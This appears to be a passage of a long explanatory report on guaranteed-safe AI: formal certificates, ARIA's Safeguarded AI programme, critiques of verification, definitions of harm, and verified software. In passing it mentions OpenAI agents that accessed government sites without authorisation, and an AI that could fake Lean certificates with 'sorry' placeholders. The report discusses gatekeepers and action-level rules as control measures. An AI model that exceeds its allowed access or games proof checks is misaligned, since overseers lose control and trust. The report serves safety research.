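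The classic example is a Lyapunov function. It is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls whenever the system moves. Suppose that with the backup running, the tank loses a tenth of its excess over a room temperature of 20 degrees each minute:

T_next = 20 + 0.9 · (T − 20)

The quantity V = (T − 20)² shrinks by 19% every minute, whatever the temperature T. It therefore approaches zero, and the tank settles towards 20 degrees without ever moving away from it. This algebra covers every possible starting temperature, so there is no need to simulate them all.

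A similar function can limit a probability. Suppose the tank's temperature, in whole degrees, goes up by one each minute with probability 1/4 and down by one with probability 3/4. Take

V = 3^(T − 51)

A rise of one degree triples V and a fall divides it by three, so the average value of V a minute later is

¼ · 3V + ¾ · V/3 = V

V is never negative, does not grow on average (which makes it a supermartingale), and reaches 1 when the tank reaches 51 degrees. By a standard theorem of probability, the chance that the tank ever reaches 51 degrees is therefore at most V's starting value. If the tank starts at 45 degrees, that value is 3⁻⁶, or about 0.14%.

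Nobody can write such a function by hand for a grid that a neural network controls. Researchers can instead train a second network as V, then have a verifier search for a state in which V rises when it should fall. They add each such state to the training data and repeat the process until the verifier finds none. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann describes these learned certificates as a way to have AI search for the certificate while the checker stays small and trusted. A badly trained V does no harm, because the verifier will reject it.

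However, checking may be hard if V and the controller are both networks, because proving that V falls in every state is then a network verification problem. In the 2026 verification competition, tools could handle a small drone controller but were often inconclusive on larger networks. Learned certificates are therefore realistic for small controllers but not yet for large ones.

### Three strengths of guarantee

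Dalrymple's plan of 2024 states the goal as a formula. For every starting condition C in a family I of plausible ones,

P(the system does something unsafe, starting from C) ≤ p

The limit here has to hold for each starting condition separately, including the worst, whereas ordinary tests give an average over the cases someone tried.

When p is zero, the guarantee is a yes-or-no proof, like the one about the tank with a backup. The supermartingale gives a proven limit above zero. The framework also allows a converging estimate, which would approach a correct limit given enough computing time. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that such an estimate can miss whole ways of failing, but argues that it at least becomes more trustworthy with more computing time.

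That is a much weaker assurance than a proof. An estimate that converges in the long run could still be wrong by any amount after a day or a year, unless someone can also prove how fast it improves. Such an estimate may be worth having where nothing better exists, but calling it "guaranteed" overstates the assurance, because it is more like the Alignment Research Center's heuristic arguments than a certificate.

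Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if somebody managed to build it:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with all assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the proof covers every possible world |
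| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, where there is at least a formula for how much the search has covered so far. The top levels for the other two parts are more aspirations than plans, since nobody knows how to write down everything people want.

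A high grade on one of the three scales does not make up for a low grade on another. A level 1 world model is a simulator that is itself a trained black box, so even a perfect proof about it shows only that the AI is safe inside the simulator. One world model can mix grades, though. An engineer might describe a car's brakes precisely, but a pedestrian only by the set of movements a pedestrian could make. The proof then has to cover all of those movements, just as it covered every rate of heating from 0 to 3 degrees.

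The specification can be simpler than the task. Nobody can state formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian, but "the car touches nothing" is a condition on positions and distances. Harm in general is much harder to specify. One formula in Dalrymple's plan requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing, but the formula does not define "harmed". The main objections to the framework are this missing definition and the differences between a world model and the world.

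The plan also has AI help to write the world models and specifications, because experts working alone would take too long. Everything else relies on these, so the plan again depends on an untrusted system. A small program can check a proof, but no program can check that a world model is true or that a specification says what people meant. Dalrymple therefore wants people to review every change that the AI suggests. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, what people have to trust is concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, and that the usefulness of AI for this work still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. Reviewers have less to read than if they were auditing the network, but a subtle error they missed would undermine every proof that followed.

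### Rules for language-model agents

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the framework but argues that it is best suited to fields with settled science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. According to the paper, the framework holds little promise for chatbots because natural language is too open for anyone to specify what a safe answer is.

An agent's actions are easier to specify than its words. Suppose a company lets a language model pay its invoices. The model can write any text, but money moves only when it sends a request to the payment software. A small program between the two can refuse any payment above £500, or to anyone who isn't on a list of approved suppliers. The program never reads the model's prompt or reasoning, so neither can change which payments it allows. As long as every payment has to pass through the program, and the agent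 can't edit the list, the rule holds for all prompts, including ones nobody tested.

Software engineers have written access rules like this for decades, and some tools that enforce them now come with proofs. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division used the proof assistant Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may do what, and that Cedar answers a request in under a millisecond. A proof about the rule language gives people reason to believe that the software will apply their rules as written, but not that the rules are the right ones.

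The invoice rule has gaps. The agent could send a hundred payments of £499 to the same supplier. A daily limit would stop that. As with the tank, the program would refuse any payment that could push the total over the limit. But the agent could still pay a forged invoice from an approved supplier, because the rule covers only amounts and names. The company wants the agent to pay only genuine invoices, and a short program can't check whether an invoice is genuine. A second language model could judge whether each invoice looks genuine, but its instructions would be a level 2 specification, written in ordinary language and interpreted by another black box.

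Rules are also easier to enforce on actions than on plans. By Rice's theorem, no checker can decide for every script an agent might write whether running it will delete a certain file, but the operating system can let the script run and refuse any attempt to delete that file. Similarly, enforcing a list of permitted websites on every connection would have blocked the OpenAI agents that accessed government sites without authorisation, whatever their reasons. But a research agent may need thousands of sites that nobody could list beforehand, so a list short enough to be safe may make the agent useless. The tank's verifier also sacrificed some usefulness for safety when it refused a harmless plan.

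Some systems prove part of the agent's work as well as restricting its actions. Koomullil's system assesses whether a product falls under a patent, a job that can take experts tens to hundreds of hours. A patent claim is a list of features, and a product infringes the claim only if it has all of them. Machine learning splits the claim into features, finds passages about the product, and scores how well each feature and passage match. Verified Lean code then adjusts the scores where one feature depends on another and combines them into a figure for how much of the claim the product covers.

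For three equally important features that don't depend on one another, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give a coverage of 70%. The certificate shows that this calculation is correct. If the language model gave 0.9 to a feature that the product doesn't have, the certificate would still be valid. Koomullil acknowledges this and compares the system to a verified calculator whose user is responsible for the numbers they enter.

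Lean lets a programmer write "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, and its trusted kernel accepts the placeholder as if it were a proof. An AI that had to supply certificates could therefore pass the kernel's check without proving anything. Koomullil's pipeline adds a second check that lists everything each proof assumes and rejects any proof that relies on more than Lean's three standard axioms.

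The proofs cover less than the paper's title may suggest. Lean has checked that the coverage figure always lies between 0 and 100, that it equals the intended weighted average, and that the dependencies between features are never circular. It has also checked the program that produces these certificates. The results about the other four uses, such as testing whether a different reading of the patent changes the outcome, are mostly informal sketches. Koomullil, who works for a company in this field, tried the system on one invented claim about a memory module, so there is no court decision to compare the result with.

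Ordinary software was also less likely to get the weighted average wrong than any other part of the job. The hard part is the matching. The invented claim has 15 elements, and if a model judged each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 15 right only 46% of the time. Under the rule that a product must have every feature, one wrong judgement can reverse the answer. Splitting a task this way is more useful when the formal part is long and error-prone. Tax is a good candidate, because a language model could read the figures from someone's documents, a person could check them, and a verified program could then apply hundreds of interlocking rules.

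### ARIA's change of course

The best evidence on whether the full framework is practical comes from a £59 million programme funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In 2024 Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned for experts to use AI to help build a "gatekeeper", a system that models the effects of another AI's actions and keeps it within agreed limits. The programme would then show, in at least one narrow field, that an AI with a quantitative guarantee could outperform existing operations and be more robust. Balancing an electricity grid was one candidate. Full use of the system in the chosen field had to be worth billions of pounds.

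The larger, political aim of such demonstrations was to persuade experts around the world that this was feasible, so that governments and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Dalrymple argued that rivals could keep to such an agreement if the work took less than 15 years and the guarded systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unguarded ones in the meantime.

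In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for £18 million to found a single team to handle the machine learning, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a grant listing. The team would have adapted leading AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. In November ARIA cancelled the competition before choosing a winner. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that ordinary models would soon acquire most of the abilities the team was meant to develop, and that the competition would probably end without a winner. When he mentioned this to a colleague, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping it immediately.

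In 2026 ARIA made a second cancellation, dropping a planned round of funding for physical applications, the stage that came closest to a real grid or a real tank. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that these projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to give people access to powerful AI than an open-ended chat service. That would reduce the danger only if the riskiest models stayed out of general circulation, and ARIA concluded from the pace of progress that it could no longer count on this. The early projects continued, including one whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of it.

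Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published the revised plan in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to software tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write, store and check formal models and proofs. According to the plan, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the aim is now to make society harder to damage. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA thinks the need is most urgent and the prospects for proof are best. Dalrymple had already suggested starting with a verified firewall for the internet connections on which power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend. He added that results come faster in information technology than elsewhere, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly.

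The new target also requires less cooperation, because a verified firewall protects its owner even from attackers who haven't agreed to any restrictions. A gatekeeper constrains only the AI systems whose owners choose to install it.

None of this shows that the original idea fails, because ARIA cancelled the decisive experiments before anyone ran them. The 2024 plan set out to refute three sceptical claims: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that AI which provably meets a specification can't compete with AI that doesn't, and that even if it could, hardly anyone would use it. Work on the first continues until the end of 2027, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active teams on supermartingale certificates and on certifying AI agents. The second and third remain as open as they were in 2024. ARIA's account of its reasons is self-reported, but it is consistent with the decisions.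 Faster progress in AI does make one part of the plan easier, since better models find proofs more quickly.

The strategy has fared worse than the technology. It depended on the most dangerous models staying under control for several years while governments came to accept a common standard, and within two years the programme had stopped relying on either. Success in cybersecurity would not make up for the cancelled demonstrations, because a firewall's behaviour follows largely from its own code, which engineers can read in full, while a guarantee for a power grid also depends on weather, ageing equipment and millions of customers.

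## Does a proof about a model hold in the real world?

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that nobody can prove that a running program will work. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures that people can prove things about with certainty, from programs running on a machine, which are chains of physical causes and effects that people can learn about only from experience. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

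One of his targets was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who wrote in 1969 that pure deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it "in any given environment". The logician Jon Barwise left out those four words when he quoted Hoare in a column about the dispute, and a reader corrected him. Barwise replied that "environment" was ambiguous, since it could mean the real surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

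### The replies to Fetzer

Ten verification researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter headed *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They complained that he had attacked a straw man, because their field did not promise absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer answered that he had found the promise in the writings of Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra. He also denied calling verification useless. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. He objected to people pursuing relative verification in the belief that it was absolute.

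Other critics tried to narrow the gap between program and machine. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports the reply of Bevier, Smith and Young, who pointed out that engineers can model a computer down to its individual logic gates. A physical gate doesn't always behave like the logical function it stands for, but they thought the difference too small to matter. They added that if such differences ruled out useful mathematical models, physical science would be impossible too.

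Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, briefly refutes the claim that it is impossible to prove that a program running on real hardware meets its specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, any program meets it, even on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step. This shows that "impossible" was too strong, but a specification that every program meets is no use to an engineer.

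Barwise's answer, which has lasted best, was that program verification is applied mathematics, like using geometry to measure a field. A theorem about a model applies to the real thing only as far as the two match, and there is usually no way to prove that they match. He called confusing the two the "Fallacy of Identification". Computers are relatively easy to model because people built them and understand how they work, but users and surroundings are much harder. Barwise observed that many bugs are not programming errors, since the program does what its designers intended but is used in a situation they failed to anticipate. He considered the solar system far easier to model than a user, because a good model of a user might have to include her beliefs about the program, her wishes and how quickly she can use a mouse.

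In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel still test the code that their proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, and the system's timing. Paulson also mentions a study of C compilers that found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, and concludes that people don't seem to find bugs in verified code. This partly answers Littlewood and Strigini, who complained in 2011 that nobody was counting how often "proved" properties turned out to be false, but a few heavily studied systems are a small sample.

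For digital computers, then, the gap between model and machine is real but small. Premise 3, that formal proof can give assurance about untested situations, is harder to defend when the proof must also cover the computer's surroundings.

### A proof that landed on Mars

Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that people can model physical and social systems precisely enough to prove limits on what an AI does in them. Andrew Dickson replied in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the design of the onboard landing system had no errors for any permitted input.

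*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's point that this guarantee covered only the internal workings of the software. Nobody proved that the rover would land, or that a short circuit or a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software. Since about half of all Mars missions have failed, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from roughly 50% to roughly 40%. That reduction is well worth having on an expensive mission, but it falls far short of guaranteeing success.

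Ammann, who wrote the response and now directs ARIA's programme, accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that a sound overapproximation is enough, meaning a model that allows for everything that can really happen. Ammann is right about the logic, but somebody still has to find out whether the model does allow for everything. If the tank in the earlier example can warm by 6 degrees a minute and the model assumes at most 3, the tank can overheat even though the proof is valid.

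Ammann offers a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind as evidence that a rough model can be good enough. The robot trained entirely in simulation, where the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest thing to model. The engineers represented this contact with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. But Ammann notes that the spring model has no certified limit on its error. A model that is right often enough to win matches may still be wrong on a particular stroke, and an error like that matters far more in surgery than in table tennis.

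A runtime monitor can catch such an error only if the error affects something the monitor measures, and early enough for the backup to act. Grid operators measure voltage continuously and can disconnect a line within a fraction of a second, but a monitor that detected an engineered virus from the first hospital admissions would be too late.

Ammann also argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that with this one the modellers at least write them down for others to inspect. This is an advantage over testing, where the assumption that the tests resemble real use often goes unstated. But the written assumptions can still be false, and inspectors may miss what the modellers missed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whom Ammann quotes, objects that a proof of safety in an open world would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty.

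### How long a guarantee lasts

A model also needs data on the initial state of the world. Dickson considers collecting this data unrealistic for threats that involve people. His example is Google scientists' map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, which covers a millionth of the organ and takes up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete data, and that a range of possible starting values is enough to show that a quantity stays below a limit.

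Whether a range is enough depends on how quickly it widens. Suppose a sensor is accurate to 0.01 units and the uncertainty doubles every minute. After t minutes it is

0.01 · 2ᵗ

which is about 10 units after ten minutes and about 10,000 after twenty. To be as certain about the twentieth minute as about the tenth, the engineers would need a sensor 1,000 times more accurate. Weather behaves roughly like this, though over days instead of minutes. In a system that damps disturbances, such as a pendulum in thick oil, the range shrinks and a guarantee can last indefinitely.

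Ammann suggests approving an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier renews the approval. Dickson regards short guarantees as the most we can hope for, while Ammann thinks they could still achieve a lot. Both are right, but about different decisions. A short guarantee is enough for a controller that can hand over to a backup every minute, but someone who releases a gene-edited mosquito needs a guarantee that covers decades, because a verifier cannot withdraw its approval after the release.

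### Proving that DNA is harmless

The sharpest disagreement is about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines that synthesise DNA should not make anything without a proof that it is safe for humans. Dickson answers that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating the human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

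Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Hatfield-Dodds is not hostile to the field, having developed Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to check properties of their software with generated inputs.

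Ammann replies that a verifier could check whether a virus can enter human cells without simulating a whole body. A virus has to enter a cell to infect someone, and it does so through proteins on its surface that interact with proteins on the cell's surface. The verifier could pair each protein that the DNA codes for with each protein on the outside of human cells, and model each pair within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus can't infect people. The check would also reject some harmless DNA, including useful gene therapies, just as the tank's verifier rejects harmless plans.

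This is an improvement because it replaces "safe for humans" with a question that chemists could in principle answer, but it is still not a sound overapproximation of harm. Herpes viruses use several proteins together to enter a cell, so checking pairs could miss them. Many bacteria make people ill without entering their cells, and a wheat disease could cause a famine without infecting anyone. Verification would also require a proven limit on the error in the model of each pair, which current methods of predicting how proteins bind do not provide.

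Ammann proposes to combine the check with other defences. Laboratories would prepare antibodies against every fragment that might help a virus enter a cell, synthesis machines would refuse fragments for which no antibody works, and a monitoring network would look for the rest in the environment. Ammann acknowledges that this is beyond present abilities and offers it partly as an illustration. If it worked, much of the protection would come from the antibodies and the monitoring, which don't depend on a proof.

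A narrower rule would be much easier to prove. A machine could refuse any order that contains a sequence from a list of known pathogens, and engineers could verify the software that does the matching. The guarantee would cover only the sequences on the list, so the machine would still accept an order for a new virus.

### Building things so that proofs apply

Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers can design systems whose safety they can prove instead of verifying the world as they find it, just as programmers can avoid writing code that nobody can analyse. He points out that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules. He has also described his aim as protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, which is more modest than proving that something like a human brain will always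 behave safely.

The appeal to physics is the weaker part of this reply. Knowing the laws that govern water molecules doesn't let anyone calculate when a particular pipe will burst. Engineers use a different approximation for each kind of device, check it by experiment, and add enough extra material to compensate for what the approximation leaves out. But this practice supports Omohundro's main point. A bridge is more predictable than a hillside because people built it to behave like the model.

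Design can only help with the parts that someone designs. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own folder. But to prove that it never does damage anywhere on the internet, the programmer would need a model of every other machine it might contact, including their undiscovered bugs. The program could trigger one of those bugs with an ordinary-looking request.

A buyer also has to know that the system they get is the one the proof is about. Dickson doubts that anyone could check this for a DNA synthesiser without taking it apart, or for a chatbot at the other end of an internet connection. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures that tie a certificate to a particular system, backed by tamper-resistant hardware. A signature shows that a trusted party vouched for the system, but not that every transistor matches the design, so someone still has to inspect the factory.

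The first of Hatfield-Dodds's two further objections is that the framework moves the problem without solving it. Something can go wrong between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and physical reality. A proof may close one of these gaps, but people still have to be convinced that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong and why.

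Writing a world model forces engineers to list what could go wrong, and the verifier then checks combinations that people would overlook, so the choice between the two is less stark than this suggests. The objection is stronger where the model itself is hard to get right. If nearly all the uncertainty is about biology, a proof removes only the small part that is not.

The other objection is that explicit, verified software will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so developers will keep using both and will still have to deal with machine learning's risks. Hatfield-Dodds adds that restricting AI to being a tool would not last, because someone will repeatedly ask the tool for the best next action and have a robot carry it out. Ammann doesn't claim that verified systems could replace general AI. The response is that each application will probably be narrow, but a common set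 of methods will hopefully make many of them cheap to build. ARIA's cancelled demonstrations would have been the first serious test of whether such systems can compete.

Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications, and feared that AI capable of writing good models would itself be too dangerous. AI has since become far better at mathematics. This makes proofs easier to produce, but it doesn't supply missing measurements or settle what people mean by "safe".

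### What counts as harm

Even with a perfect world model, engineers would still need a specification. In many settings they can avoid defining harm by listing the states a system must not enter, such as a voltage above a limit, and Ammann recommends this. Where the AI's effects on people are too varied to list, somebody has to define harm.

The obvious definition of harm is that an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. In philosophers' standard counterexample, Batman dies of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. He would have died anyway, so by this definition the heart attack did not harm him.

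Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with such cases by writing down what depends on what:

```
heart stops      = heart attack
cannonball kills = cannonball hits AND heart has not stopped
Batman dies      = heart stops OR cannonball kills
```

To test whether the heart attack caused Batman's death, they remove it from the equations and hold some other facts as they actually were, including that the cannonball did not kill him. Batman then survives, so the heart attack was a cause of his death.

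Their definition of harm adds a measure of how good each outcome is for the person, u, and a default level, d, that the person could reasonably expect. Doing x harms someone if the outcome o meets two conditions:

- u(o) < d
- doing x instead of some alternative caused o instead of a better outcome

Being alive is the natural default for Batman, so the heart attack harmed him. By the same reasoning, a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake harms the refugees, even if a rebel group was about to kill everyone in the camp.

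Whether an act counts as harm depends largely on the default. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where the default is to receive one, but not in a country where waiters don't expect tips, even though the equations are the same in both places. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, and give no general method for choosing the default.

The definition of harm that Beckers and colleagues propose does not settle one of their own examples. A self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and he is injured. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely. If the car's only options were the fence and doing nothing, the definition classes the act as harm but not "strict harm", because the alternative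 was worse. Bob says that he could have avoided both if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the same act is strict harm. Beckers and colleagues say that their analysis isn't meant to resolve the dispute. It clarifies what the two sides disagree about, which would help a court, but a verifier needs the answer before the car leaves the factory.

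Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), compare the outcome with what a default action would have led to, instead of with a default level of well-being. Beckers and colleagues give the counterexample of a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient who turns out to have a rare and severe allergy. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm under this definition, yet the patient is worse off because of the drug. The two definitions are otherwise similar. According to *Counterfactual harm*, the test for strict harm is essentially the paper's own test, applied to every possible default action and with a cut-off added.

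A system that has to choose the least harmful of several options faces a further difficulty. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three hypothetical treatments for tuberculosis and ranks the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 6 die (rank 1); 5 in 6 keep a dormant infection (rank 4) | 3.5 |
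| Strong antibiotics | Half get extensively drug-resistant TB (rank 2); half recover with side effects (rank 5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5 in 6 get a less resistant form (rank 3); 1 in 6 recover fully (rank 6) | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A verifier that approved any change that helped at least as many people as it harmed would allow a switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong to weak, leaving most patients worse off than if they had not been treated.

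Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average outcomes instead, which can never produce such a circle. By that measure the three treatments are equal, although a sixth of the patients given one of them die. A doctor who cares more about deaths can give death a much lower score, but the result then depends on scores that somebody has to choose.

### What an agent knows

Honesty is difficult for a different reason. Sifakis separates behavioural properties, which concern what a system does, from cognitive properties, which concern the knowledge and reasoning behind it. "The car keeps two metres from the vehicle ahead" is behavioural. Honesty is cognitive, and Sifakis defines dishonesty in a short formula:

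says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

An agent is dishonest if it asserts something that its stored knowledge represents as false. An agent that says the Earth is flat may be lying or mistaken, and nobody can tell which from its words alone. A similar formula distinguishes a car that runs a red light when its stored knowledge includes the rule against doing so from a car that lacks the rule.

These formulas are precise enough for a proof, but they assume the agent has an explicit knowledge base that an inspector can read. A language model has billions of weights instead, and nobody can reliably tell from them whether the model "knows" that p is false. Sifakis proposes building agents with an explicit store of goals, norms and facts, but concedes that even this would not guarantee that the facts are right or that the agent obeys the norms.

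For many uses, the behavioural property is enough. If software prevents a car from entering a junction on red, it protects pedestrians whether or not the car represents the rule. Sifakis would say, correctly, that such a car hasn't shown that it understands anything, but this matters mainly where nobody can list the forbidden actions in advance.

Behavioural properties can also be hard to specify. Sifakis calls a system technical if its inputs and outputs are mathematical quantities and a formula can determine whether an output is correct. For example, a program can check whether a temperature is below 24 degrees. Checking whether "Paris" correctly answers a question about France requires knowing about the world and interpreting the words, and checking whether an answer is fair requires a judgement that people disagree about. So engineers can specify behaviour when it can be expressed in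 measurable quantities. They have a formula for honesty but no way to evaluate it, and they could evaluate a formula for harm if people agreed on the baseline.

### Guarantees that survive outside software

A proof about a physical system is only as reliable as its assumptions. If it rests on ten of them, and each has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of being false, the chance that the guarantee fails is at most

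10 × 1/1,000 = 1%

even if the proof itself is perfect. To meet the standard Sifakis sets for critical systems, 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, each of ten assumptions would have to fail less than about once in a billion hours. Testing can't establish that, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave in 1993. Outside software, proof therefore escapes the limits of testing only where the assumptions have some better support than a record of past observations.

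Engineered systems can provide that support. Because energy is conserved, a motor that can draw at most 10 kilowatts cannot keep lifting a one-tonne load faster than about a metre a second, whatever commands its software sends. An engineer can rely on this limit without having watched the motor for a billion hours, though someone still has to check that the power supply has that limit. Nothing comparable limits what a new protein does in a human body or what a reader does with a paragraph of advice.

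The setting also has to be closed enough for the engineers to list what can affect it. A warehouse closed to people is easier to cover than a street, because a locked gate can enforce the assumption that nobody is in the aisle, and a sensor can check it. The period the proof covers has to be short enough that small errors in the starting measurements don't grow past the safety margin before the next check.

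Under these conditions, premise 3 holds in the physical world, and a proof can cover combinations of events that no test included. A warehouse robot, a chemical reactor or a section of railway might qualify. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted the same assurance for drones over a city and for the design of new organisms. In those cases, even a proof with rigorous steps would yield only an estimate, because it would depend on facts about people, weather and biology that nobody can bound tightly enough.

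## Can proof make AI-written software trustworthy?

It is far easier to prove things about ordinary software than about weather or people, because engineers can read all of the code and a digital computer almost always executes it as written. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan uses this by having an AI write ordinary code with a proof attached. People who check the proof can use the code without having to trust the AI.

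### Verified software before AI

An operating system's kernel controls everything else on the computer, so one bug in it can defeat every other protection. seL4 is a small kernel whose designers proved that it does what its specification requires in every case. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and 480,000 lines of proof. The code took two person-years and the proof eleven, and the team spent another nine improving its proof tools.

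Other projects also needed many lines of proof for each line of code:

| Verified software | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, operating-system kernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 |
| certiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 |
| SHA-256 and HMAC, cryptographic functions | 407 | 14,400 | 35 |
| RockSalt, which isolates programs in a web browser | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

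CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, took three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof combined. Fisher and her co-authors think it took less effort than the seL4 kernel partly because its specification is simpler. A compiler's specification is that the translated program must behave as the original does, while a kernel's correct behaviour takes longer to describe.

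In 2011 John Regehr reported testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs to expose bugs. It found 325 bugs in the compilers, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which no proof covered at the time, and in its model of the hardware. About six years of processor time found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, where every other compiler tested had them.

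*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in three verified systems that each run across several networked computers. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the unverified code did not behave as the proofs assumed.

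These studies begin to provide the data on failed proofs that Littlewood and Strigini found missing. They suggest that such failures are rare and that the remaining bugs are concentrated in the proofs' assumptions.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, went further and had professional hackers attack verified software. Its HACMS programme first gave the hackers six weeks with several vehicles and their source code. They found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle and could take control of a quadcopter from its operator in mid-flight. Engineers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that it discards any message without valid credentials. The hackers had another six weeks to attack it and could not break in.

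The next round added Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. On both aircraft, seL4 divided a computer into two parts, with the critical code in one and an ordinary Linux system in the other. The hackers started with full control of the Linux part. They could destroy the camera software there, but after six weeks they had not broken out or disturbed the flight. In one test they attacked the quadcopter from the inside while it was in the air, and it kept flying.

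Some of the improvement came from redesign, since the original quadcopter had almost no security. The engineers also assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to the aircraft. But the second round is encouraging for anyone who has to use an untrusted AI, because the engineers had proved nothing about the Linux software and had instead verified the critical code and the kernel that kept Linux away from it. Results like these make cybersecurity, which ARIA's programme chose in 2026, a sensible place to start.

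### How AI changes the cost

At seL4's rate of eleven person-years for 10,000 lines, proving a million-line program correct would take 1,100 person-years. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says verified software is rare more because people have to write proofs by hand than because of any weakness in the theory.

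An AI can take over this work even if it makes many mistakes. The proof about the squaring program depended on noticing that total equals i² every time the computer reaches the "while" line. Programmers call such a fact a loop invariant, and finding one is often the hardest part of a proof. Suppose a language model guesses that total equals 2i. Both are 0 at the start, but after one pass total is 1 and 2i is 2, so the verifier rejects the guess. The model then tries "total is at least i". This is true on every pass, but it only shows that the result is at least n, not that it equals n². The model can keep guessing until it reaches i², and the wrong guesses only take time.

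*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 499 problems about loops in C programs, using open models on a single local machine. The best model solved 431 of them (86%), and a model a fifteenth of its size solved 342. The smaller model's proofs were just as reliable, because the same verifier had checked them.

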